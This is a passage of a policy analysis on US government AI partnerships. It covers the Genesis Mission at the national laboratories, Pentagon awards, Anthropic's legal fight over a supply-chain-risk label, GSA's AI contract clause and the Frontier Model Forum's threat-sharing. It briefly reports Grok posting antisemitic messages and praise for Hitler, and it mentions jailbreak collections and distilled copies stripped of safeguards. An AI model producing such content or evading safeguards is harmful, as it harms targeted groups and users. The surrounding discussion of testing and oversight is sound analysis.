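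The accord has four layers. A company runs controls on its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure problems are fixed. None of this is legally required. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

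A small developer can also hire outside auditors, but the internal layers would be harder to copy. A company of 15 people would struggle to form a team separate from the people whose work it checked, and many start-ups have boards too small to supply an independent committee. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it does not yet affect most start-ups.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they acknowledged in the accord that its measures might eventually become law. If that happens, a new company reaching the frontier would have to comply with rules based on practices its six largest competitors had already adopted.

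## AI companies in the national laboratories

All six companies that signed the September accord except Meta also have agreements to bring AI into the Energy Department's national laboratories. Three of the department's 17 laboratories work on nuclear weapons, and most of the others study subjects such as particle physics, fusion and new materials. Supplying a model to scientists is different from testing it for weapons risk, but it puts a company in contact with the same department and sometimes the same laboratory. Unlike a safety test, it could also give the company the government's scientific data and regular corrections from people with more expertise than the model.

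### What the scientists use

OpenAI has the most sensitive known deployment. Its reasoning models run on Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), researchers at the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the models. The company describes the work as complex scientific and national research, which may or may not include weapon design.

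Lawrence Livermore also uses Claude, though Anthropic has not said whether any of this runs on classified computers. In December 2025, Anthropic also offered the department a team of engineers to build AI agents for its most urgent problems and connect Claude to laboratory instruments. The company hoped Claude could speed up energy permits, help detect pandemics early and draw on fifty years of the department's research. Much of this was still an aspiration, and Anthropic wrote of "potential future arrangements".

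Google DeepMind has offered its tools most widely. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*, it promised scientists at all 17 laboratories accelerated access, starting with AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses. That tool runs on Google Cloud, which suggests scientists use it for unclassified research. In July 2026 Google Cloud (2026) added $40 million of AI usage and cloud credits. OpenAI pledged $7 million the same month, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI commits $7 million to boost US scientific research through AI* (2026). Of that, $4 million was to give about 2,000 researchers access to its coding tool, Codex, or roughly $2,000 each.

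Most developers would struggle to match OpenAI's place on Venado, a classified machine. A developer would need the laboratory's interest and enough trust in the laboratory to hand over a copy of its model. Because the government owns Venado, the developer would not need a backer with an approved cloud, though Anthropic needed one for its NNSA tests. Developers of open-weight models have an advantage because a laboratory can download their models and install them on a closed network without their help.

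### The Genesis Mission

Most of this work now falls under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a platform that would join the department's supercomputers and data in one system for research with AI. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order, quoted in *Genesis Mission datasets*, calls federal scientific data the largest collection of its kind in the world and proposes using it to train "scientific foundation models", which are large general models that researchers can adapt to particular fields.

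On 18 December the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and a few young firms such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which apply AI to materials research. Particle News' *White House, DOE Secure MOUs With 24 Tech Firms for Genesis Mission* notes that the memorandums are statements of intent, not service contracts. OpenAI's memorandum provides for sharing information and sets out a path to later agreements on specific projects.

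According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each signatory either had answered a public request for information or already had a project with the laboratories. Two such requests were still open, one on AI models and one on AI for national security, and the department gave an email address for anyone else interested. CAISI has never offered developers such a clear way to take part.

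All five of CAISI's testing partners were on the December list. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with the Energy Department more than four months before CAISI announced that it would test their models, so the dates do not suggest that testing agreements helped them get into the laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing first, but the simplest explanation for the overlap is that both agencies wanted to work with the companies that had the strongest models.

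In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and laboratories work together. By July it included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). On 8 October the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, gives the amounts:

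| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| AMP and Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each |

Two chipmakers account for more than 60 percent of the total, and the three frontier developers for about a fifth. Anthropic appeared on the list about seven months after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its technology, so the dispute did not permanently exclude it. OpenAI's pledge was nearly thirty times what it had offered in July, though the two figures may cover different periods.

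### What the pledges could buy

The companies are the ones giving, at least at first, which complicates the claim that the laboratories do them favours. Their pledges are also large compared with the government's grants. The mission's main funding round was worth $293 million, about an eighth of the pledges' total face value. However, The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that federal agencies together have committed more than $5 billion to the mission.

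The most likely return for a company is continued business, because scientists who learn to work with its tools and write their software around them have a reason to keep paying when the credits run out. The department's grant rules add to this effect. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that large teams applying for the $293 million had to include a private partner. Winners get to use AI models that the industry partners supply. A company that gives away its models this way reaches hundreds of research groups that might otherwise have chosen a rival's or built their own.

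PYMNTS went further in a separate article, arguing that the Genesis Mission was "effectively enshrining" the largest cloud companies and chipmakers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and AMD, as gatekeepers of government-backed scientific computing. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has been frank about the dependence, saying in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines itself. Nvidia is helping Argonne National Laboratory build two supercomputers.

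There is little sign so far that these companies can keep others out, which is what the word "gatekeepers" implies. The Department of Energy requires products made for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one maker's hardware. It has memorandums with Cerebras and Groq, which compete with Nvidia, and it lists Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, among the mission's collaborators. Only 11 of the consortium's members joined the October pledge, so membership does not seem to require a pledge. Lock-in would show up later, in what laboratories buy once the free credits end.

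### Who can train on the government's data

*White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarized the order as sharing American data and resources with top AI companies. The order does promise "secure access" to federal and proprietary datasets, in a passage quoted by Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. But access can mean several things, and some are worth much more to a developer than others.

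When a scientist pastes experimental results into a finished model, the company learns something only if it can see and keep the conversation. The Department of Energy can also tune a model by training it further on narrower material. The department's *Genesis Mission Models Team* lists reasoning models tuned for the department and for NNSA among the team's deliverables. A tuned model holds traces of the data, so it matters whether the company can take that version away. A company could also use laboratory data to help train its next commercial model, which would benefit all of its customers.

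Training commercial models on data that rivals cannot get would give incumbents a clear advantage. The December announcements from the department, OpenAI and Anthropic neither permit this nor rule it out, and they do not settle who owns inventions that scientists make with a partner's model. OpenAI left these matters to later agreements, which may differ by project. The concern that large partners are training commercial models on the government's data is therefore unconfirmed. The department could easily clarify the rules by publishing a standard clause on training and ownership.

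The Department of Energy has been more open about a project with a much smaller company, Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models. In July 2026 the two announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) sets out some of the terms. Laboratory material enters the project only after the department's release review, and the model will not have blanket access to the department's systems. Outside contributors keep ownership of their data and set the terms of its use, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Because Arcee will publish the finished model, any benefit from the data will also be available to its competitors.

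The release review also limits Arcee's advantage. If the review clears a file to leave the laboratory, a rival could in principle ask for it too. The rival would still lack the help of scientists who choose the files, turn them into realistic tasks and judge the answers.

### What a correction is worth

A fusion physicist might ask a model why a simulation failed and get an answer that attributes the failure to the wrong setting. If the physicist explains the mistake, the developer has a hard question, a wrong answer and the reason it is wrong, which it can use to test or train its next model.

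Both companies with models in the weapons laboratories say they learn from working with scientists. OpenAI and the Department of Energy held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" at nine laboratories, where more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields. The scientists gave structured feedback "to inform future system development". Anthropic expects to use what it learns from its work with the department to improve its tools. Neither company has published a measure of how much its models improved as a result.

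If 1,000 scientists each spent eight hours giving feedback and their time was worth $150 an hour, the session would have cost about $1.2 million to buy. That is small for a company that can pledge $200 million, so OpenAI did not need the laboratories to get physicists' opinions. A start-up could also hire specialists, though fewer of them. Knowledge of particular places is hard to buy, such as how one accelerator's detectors malfunction or why an old simulation code gives odd results on a new machine.

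Secrecy limits what a company can learn from its most sensitive work. Corrections that scientists type into a classified system would not reach OpenAI's engineers unless officials cleared them for release. The Venado deployment may therefore improve OpenAI's standing with the government more than it improves its models. OpenAI probably learns more from the open sessions, though they carry less prestige.

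Advocates of the capture theory might expect a feedback loop in which better models attract more scientists, whose corrections improve the models further. Such a loop is plausible, but it would matter mainly in narrow fields where few experts work outside the laboratories, because laboratory scientists are a tiny share of these companies' users.

### Whether newcomers can get in

Arcee's work on Genesis-Science-1 suggests that the department does not reserve its laboratories for the largest developers. When Arcee announced the project, its biggest model had 400 billion parameters. Genesis-Science-1 is to have around a trillion, and Arcee planned to release it before the end of 2026. The company provides the computing power and does the training, while scientists at the laboratories supply reviewed data, define the research tasks, design the tests and check the results.

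The Department of Energy had its own reasons for wanting an open model. Its *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from that dependence, so an agency acting in their interest would have been unlikely to pay scientists to help build a free alternative.

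In August the department widened the project into the Genesis Open Models Initiative. The Department of Energy (2026) invited other organisations to supply open-weight models, scientific data or help with adapting models to particular fields. Models must have "transparent provenance", and offers of data go through five checks, including scientific fit and the rights attached to the material. The first deadline for data to train the base model came only a week after the launch announcement, and those chosen had two more weeks to deliver. That suited organisations with material ready, but the department expected new deadlines every three months. On the initiative's portal, the department named Arcee as the only existing industry partner and said it was accepting more.

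Reflection AI is a weaker counterexample. The New York company had no public product when it agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the department, and it did not unveil its first model, Beam, until more than four months later. But Reflection was hardly an outsider. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, that Nvidia backs it and that its chief executive put its value at $25 billion. It has since signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion. Its case shows that a new company can enter quickly if investors already expect it to become large.

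The mission's research grants reached far more organisations. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals, a departmental record according to Darío Gil, who directs the mission. In July it chose 278, about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies made up 157 of the 342 institutions taking part.

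By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 new, larger awards worth $159 million in total, about $13 million each. A fusion company leads one, and universities and laboratories lead most of the rest. The American Institute of Physics reported in November that Gil had rejected claims that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

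These numbers show that the department spread its research money widely, but they do not measure exclusivity among AI developers. The grants mostly pay researchers to use AI on problems such as fusion, enzymes and rare-earth metals. A university with a grant to study RNA does not compete with OpenAI and may well become one of its users. The relevant cases for judging exclusivity are Arcee, Reflection and the next developer to offer a model to the open initiative.

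### What the newcomers received

No public figures allow a comparison in dollars, because the large partners have announced what they will give and not what they receive. The comparison has to be in kind:

| Developer | What it provides | What it is known to receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models on Venado, $200 million pledge | Structured feedback from more than 1,000 scientists, and users across the weapons laboratories |
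| Anthropic | Claude at Livermore, $150 million pledge | Lessons for its tools, and users at Livermore |
| Google | Early access for all 17 laboratories, $150 million pledge | Users at the laboratories |
| Arcee AI | Computing power, training and a free model | Reviewed data, research tasks, tests and expert checking |
| Reflection AI | Models | A supply agreement |

On paper, Arcee has the best terms, since the department has promised it data and scientists' time to build a particular model. Unlike Arcee, the large partners have a place in the daily work of thousands of researchers. OpenAI also has a presence on a classified machine, which could help it more in government sales than any dataset.

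Arcee also had to secure the computing power itself, and its announcements mention no federal payment for the training. The department could have let Arcee use its supercomputers. Because it left the computing to Arcee, only developers that could raise the money for a trillion-parameter model could have accepted the same offer.

Genesis-Science-1 also raises a safety question that the closed models do not, because once Arcee publishes the weights, anyone can download a model that scientists have trained to plan and carry out long technical projects. The laboratories will run the model in a controlled system that requires human approval for decisions involving safety, but people who download it can run it without that system. The release review should keep sensitive laboratory files out of the training data, though it does not cover what the model learns from other sources. Neither Arcee's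 announcements nor the department's mention a test for weapons risk before release. The department runs the weapons laboratories and belongs to CAISI's TRAINS group, so Arcee is better placed than most small developers to ask for one.

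## Defense contracts and safety testing

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a public agreement at the time to let the US government test their models. Google and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, about ten months later, so a public testing agreement was not a requirement for receiving an award.

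### The order of events

The $200 million is a ceiling. OpenAI's award, which the Pentagon made in June 2025 and announced again with the other three in July, initially committed only about $2 million. Civilian sales went through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government and negotiates prices for all agencies. Starting in August 2025, the GSA announced a series of deals that let any agency use a company's models free or for a token price.

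| Developer | First public US testing agreement | Known use on classified systems | Pentagon award, up to $200 million | Government-wide civilian deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | From April 2024, in NNSA's tests | July 2025 | August 2025, $1 per agency |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | May 2024, on Microsoft's top-secret cloud | June 2025 | August 2025, $1 per agency |
| Google | May 2026 | On trial by June 2026 | July 2025 | August 2025, 47 cents per agency |
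| xAI | May 2026 | On trial by June 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025, 42 cents per agency |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2024, as host for OpenAI's GPT-4 | None | September 2025, Copilot free for up to a year for some users |
| Meta | None by early December 2026 | No announced date | None | September 2025, free Llama models |

Two of these six developers had testing agreements by July 2025, and both won Pentagon awards, but that would have happened 40 percent of the time if the Pentagon had chosen four of the six at random. Microsoft and Meta, which won no award, may not have wanted one, since Microsoft already sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud and Meta gave its models away.

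The civilian deals show no link to testing, since all six companies got one, including Meta, which had no testing agreement then and still has none. The pattern for classified use is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached intelligence agencies through Microsoft three months before OpenAI signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Claude is the only model in the table whose first known classified use was a safety test.

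Public agreements may not cover all cooperation, and the British government had already tested Google's models. xAI is the better counterexample because it had much less outside testing on the public record when it won its award.

The sale could also come first and lead to a test. An agency that has bought a model has reason to want it tested, and a company that hopes for more business has reason to agree. No public evidence shows that this happened with Google or xAI, but the dates are consistent with it.

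### What else could explain the awards

Model quality explains much of the list. The four winners were building some of the strongest American models in mid-2025, while Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring. xAI released Grok 4, which did very well on several benchmarks, only days before its award. That same week, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, which would have given a buyer that put much weight on safety an obvious reason to wait. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon that September to question xAI's award.

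Access to approved computing helps explain how quickly a company could deliver. Anthropic could use Amazon's classified cloud, OpenAI could use Microsoft's, and Google had its own. That access does not explain xAI's award, since xAI had no comparable history with government systems. The awards paid for prototypes, so a company could win one first and arrange secure computing later.

Lobbying spending alone does not explain the awards. Meta spent roughly $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, many times what OpenAI spent, but did not get an award. The role of political closeness is hard to judge in xAI's case. Its owner, Elon Musk, was one of Trump's closest advisers until May 2025 but quarrelled with him publicly in June, a month before the company received its award.

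Price mattered most on the civilian side. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees and a business chatbot subscription costs $30 a month per employee. The agency would normally pay $3.6 million a year, but under the Anthropic and OpenAI deals it would have paid $1. A start-up cannot match that for even a few agencies. This is a real advantage for incumbents, but it comes from having investors who will fund a long period of losses and doesn't depend on government testing.

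Testing may still have helped a little, by putting a developer's model on a classified system and its staff in touch with officials. Anthropic fits that description best, so its later history with the Pentagon is the most informative case.

### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that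 language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. Agencies more typically apply this label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

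Besides affecting Anthropic's own contract, the label restricts defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). An engineering firm that had built its tools around Claude would have to rebuild them or keep a second set for military projects, and some firms would find it simpler to switch to another model for all their work.

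Emails disclosed in court between Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, show that the two sides were fighting over guardrails rather than access to the model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*). By then, NNSA's specialists had spent about a year looking for ways to misuse Claude, and Commerce had tested it as well. No public account suggests that the testers' findings played a part in the dispute. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, and a good record with another department's nuclear weapons specialists did not address that objection.

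Commerce had meanwhile renewed its testing agreement with Anthropic and was paying specialists to study the model's dangers, while another department was removing the model from its systems because it considered the model dangerous.

Replacing Claude took time. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Two of those three companies had signed their first public testing agreements only a month earlier. Eight vendors also agreed to supply AI for the department's classified environments. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes this as a change in the Pentagon's preferred suppliers that still keeps it from depending on a single company. Anthropic had a head start because it was on classified networks early, but several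 rivals were close behind, so the Pentagon could drop it.

### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

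The other designation is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September a panel of that court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued integration into its systems was a risk the statute covers. Because either designation was enough to keep Claude out, Anthropic's win in California did not restore its military business.

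On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction. As of 20 November, when Morse wrote, the court had not announced a decision and the exclusion remained in force.

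The outcome matters to companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic said in its petition that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic refused a contract term, not a safety test, and no agency is publicly known to have excluded a company for refusing a test. Meta has kept its government-wide deal without a testing agreement. Still, a company that sells to the government and is asked to agree to a "voluntary" test now has a recent example of one being excluded for refusing a different demand.

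### The new clause for buying AI

A contract clause can make a voluntary practice compulsory without a new law, because a company that wants the sale has to accept the clause. GSA published a first draft of such a clause on 6 March 2026, the same day the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal. It revised the draft in June and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the objectors, and that one of the industry's worries was that the clause might shut out open-source AI.

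The final text took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before the formal rulemaking that is to follow. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents, and document or office tools in which a language model is an important feature, if the model handles government data. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally.

Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem, so the final version gives the contractor less certainty. A contractor must report within seven calendar days any change that materially weakens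 the model's safety guardrails.

None of this requires a bidder to have a testing agreement with CAISI or to have passed a weapons-risk test. The clause provides for automated assessments, which probably means giving the model a set of questions and scoring its answers, a much less extensive test than a year of red-teaming by cleared weapons specialists. But "safety" is a broad term and the list of factors is open-ended, so an agency could later add questions about biology or hacking without changing the clause.

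The June draft would also have let the government run these checks unannounced, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. There is good reason for the secrecy, as with the NSA's cyber benchmark, but it favours companies that already know how officials test, which some could learn from CAISI.

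NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes a March 2026 memorandum under which CAISI supports the evaluation needs of USAi, GSA's platform for trying out and buying AI. According to GSA, CAISI provides tools and advice on choosing benchmarks and helps with hands-on testing in agencies' ordinary work. Most of this work concerns whether a model does office tasks well, but it also means that the centre that tests a few large developers' models for weapons risk advises the agency that decides how the government tests what it buys. If GSA adopts CAISI's methods, the developers that partner with CAISI will know those methods better than other bidders will.

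The GSA's AI contract clause overrides a contractor's policies and terms of service where they conflict, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Companies will read that provision closely after a dispute that began with a vendor's limits on use.

GSA's clause does not bind every agency. A government-wide rule would normally come from the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation. In October, industry and legal experts urged that council to set standards for agencies that use AI to judge bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Testing the AI that agencies buy is a separate problem.

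### How a voluntary test becomes a requirement

Lawyers and analysts expect the pressure to participate to be informal at first. Under the June executive order, developers can offer their strongest cyber-capable models for review before release. In a warning to clients about the order, the law firm Ropes & Gray argued that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet, and that companies that stay out may face pressure or damage to their reputation. It cited California's certification of AI vendors for state contracts as an example of how a rule for one purpose can set expectations across a market.

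TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggested that companies holding or seeking government contracts might have to take part "as an unofficial requirement", and advised technology managers to treat "voluntary" as provisional.

Both were writing about what might happen, and no contract that depended on such a review has become public. An agency could require a government test as a condition of bidding. It could make testing one of its scoring criteria, so that an untested bidder could still win but would start behind. Or an official choosing between two similar products could prefer the one that other officials had already examined, without recording that reason. A losing bidder could see and challenge a written condition, but an unwritten preference would be nearly impossible to prove.

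A formal requirement would also be hard to meet because testers are scarce. CAISI has been completing about 24 evaluations a year. If agencies held five AI competitions a year with ten bidders in each, and every bidder needed a separate test, CAISI would have to run 50 tests, about twice its current number, in addition to any for its existing partners. Officials would then have to choose whom to test first, and companies that already had agreements would be well placed.

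The government has handled a similar problem better with cloud computing. A company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies generally needs a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. This is expensive, and small firms complain about it, but the company can hire an approved private assessor to do the examination. Companies cannot hire NNSA or the NSA in this way, and when only a government body can do the required testing, that body has control over who may bid.

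### What this means for a small vendor

Most small companies that sell AI to the government build products, such as tools for summarising case files, on top of another company's model rather than training a frontier model themselves. A requirement to use a government-tested model might be easy for them to meet, because they could buy access to Claude or GPT. But it would limit their choice of suppliers to companies with testing agreements, which also sell directly to the same agencies, sometimes for one dollar.

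Under GSA's clause, a main contractor does not have to pass on certain requirements about the origin, ownership and foreign control of AI components to suppliers of fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data along with the weights. The exception does not cover models released with only their weights. Few of the strongest downloadable models are fully open, so a small vendor that wants to avoid the big closed suppliers will often have to choose between a weaker model and more paperwork.

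The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. A large developer that sells its own model can answer most questions about it from its own records, while a small vendor has to get the answers from a supplier for whom it may be a minor customer. The vendor also has to notice when the supplier updates its model in a way that weakens the safeguards, because the contractor, not the supplier, must report the change within seven days.

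If the government ends an order because of the vendor's failure, GSA caps what the vendor owes towards removing the system at 25 percent of the order's value. On a $400,000 order the cap is $100,000, which would be negligible for OpenAI but might be a year's profit for a firm of ten people. Suspension is probably the greater danger for such a small firm, which could lose its only federal income while officials decided whether a model was safe.

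A small company that trains its own model can bid under the current clause without contacts at CAISI, and the government can do its own testing after buying the model. Testing after purchase suits newcomers much better than testing before bidding, because the officials who want the product also have a reason to get it tested. The company would lose this protection if an agency began asking for a CAISI evaluation with the bid, since CAISI has no public procedure for requesting one.

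## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing of threat information

CAISI has no public procedure for requesting a test, but the Frontier Model Forum publishes its conditions for joining. The Forum is the industry body through which Anthropic offered to share its classifier method. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Chris Meserole, its executive director, named the same six members to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Members can privately warn one another about ways to misuse their models, including for biological and nuclear weapons.

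### What it takes to join

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under the section of the tax code for business leagues, and it has a policy against lobbying. Members fund it through fees, and their employees make up its board. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". It must have a record on safety, which means publishing how it evaluates and reduces risks, having a review process that can delay or stop a release, and supporting outside evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

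A newcomer can meet the capability condition without beating the latest models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged on a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities. In December 2026, a newcomer would have to beat the best models that were widely available in December 2025.

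A company of 40 people whose open-weight model trails the leaders by eight months could probably meet the capability condition, though it might have to argue about "at scale". Writing safety guidelines would take some weeks of staff time, and outside evaluations would cost more. Publishing its weights should not disqualify it, since Meta was giving away its Llama models when it joined. The fee could be the hardest part. If the six members had split the $3 million equally, each would have paid $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the minimum three years. The Forum does not publish its fees and may charge small companies less.

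The safety condition also requires judgement, and a newcomer would be applying to a body that its competitors oversee. Under Stigler's theory, one would expect those competitors to use this discretion to keep rivals out, but no rejected applicant has come forward. xAI is not a member, although it trains frontier models and has a testing agreement with CAISI. It is not publicly known whether xAI ever applied.

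### What members tell one another

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind the attempts and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously. At first, only member companies could take part.

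The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use it to strengthen safeguards, design evaluations, detect misuse or train a model to close a known safety gap, among other safety purposes. They may not use it to improve their products in general. This limit is hard to enforce, because a company that hears that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at planning virology experiments has gained knowledge about a competitor that can't be taken back. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how, or whether, the companies enforce it.

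The agreement puts biology and nuclear weapons in the same category, but the law treats them differently. A member could tell the others in detail how its model helped a novice with a pathogen, or share a jailbreak that made its model produce text about bomb design. It could not lawfully share Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, even under the agreement. The channel is therefore probably more useful for biology.

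Members have exchanged information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used these exchanges to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May it reported concrete safety improvements at member companies. It has not described any of these improvements, or said how many warnings members have sent or how quickly others acted on them, so outsiders have only the members' word that the channel is useful.

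### Copying by competitors

On 6 April 2026, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese efforts to copy their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. This use of the channel also protects their business. The main technique is distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* covers doing so with someone else's model without permission.

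This project has a real safety rationale, because a copied model can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that once somebody releases such a copy openly, any malicious person can use it. But the copy is also a cheap competitor to the original. In Yandle's terms, the same companies are both the Baptists, who support the project on moral grounds, and the bootleggers, who stand to profit from it.

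A small American developer whose model is being copied will not receive the warning signs that the large companies share with each other. If a small developer trains on the answers of a large company's model, perhaps in breach of the terms of service, several suppliers might identify it at once and cut it off. No such case is known, but the possibility is one reason to ask what the law allows competitors to tell each other.

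### Why the channel is closed

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court may treat the exchange of prices or product plans as evidence of one. Sharing safety information can raise a similar concern, because a warning about a new model's abilities may reveal when the company plans to release it. The Forum spent about a year working with members' lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement. Meserole still asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

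Antitrust law explains why the Forum's members limit what they discuss. It is a weaker reason for limiting who may join, because rivals who jointly control something other firms need can risk violating antitrust law by excluding them.

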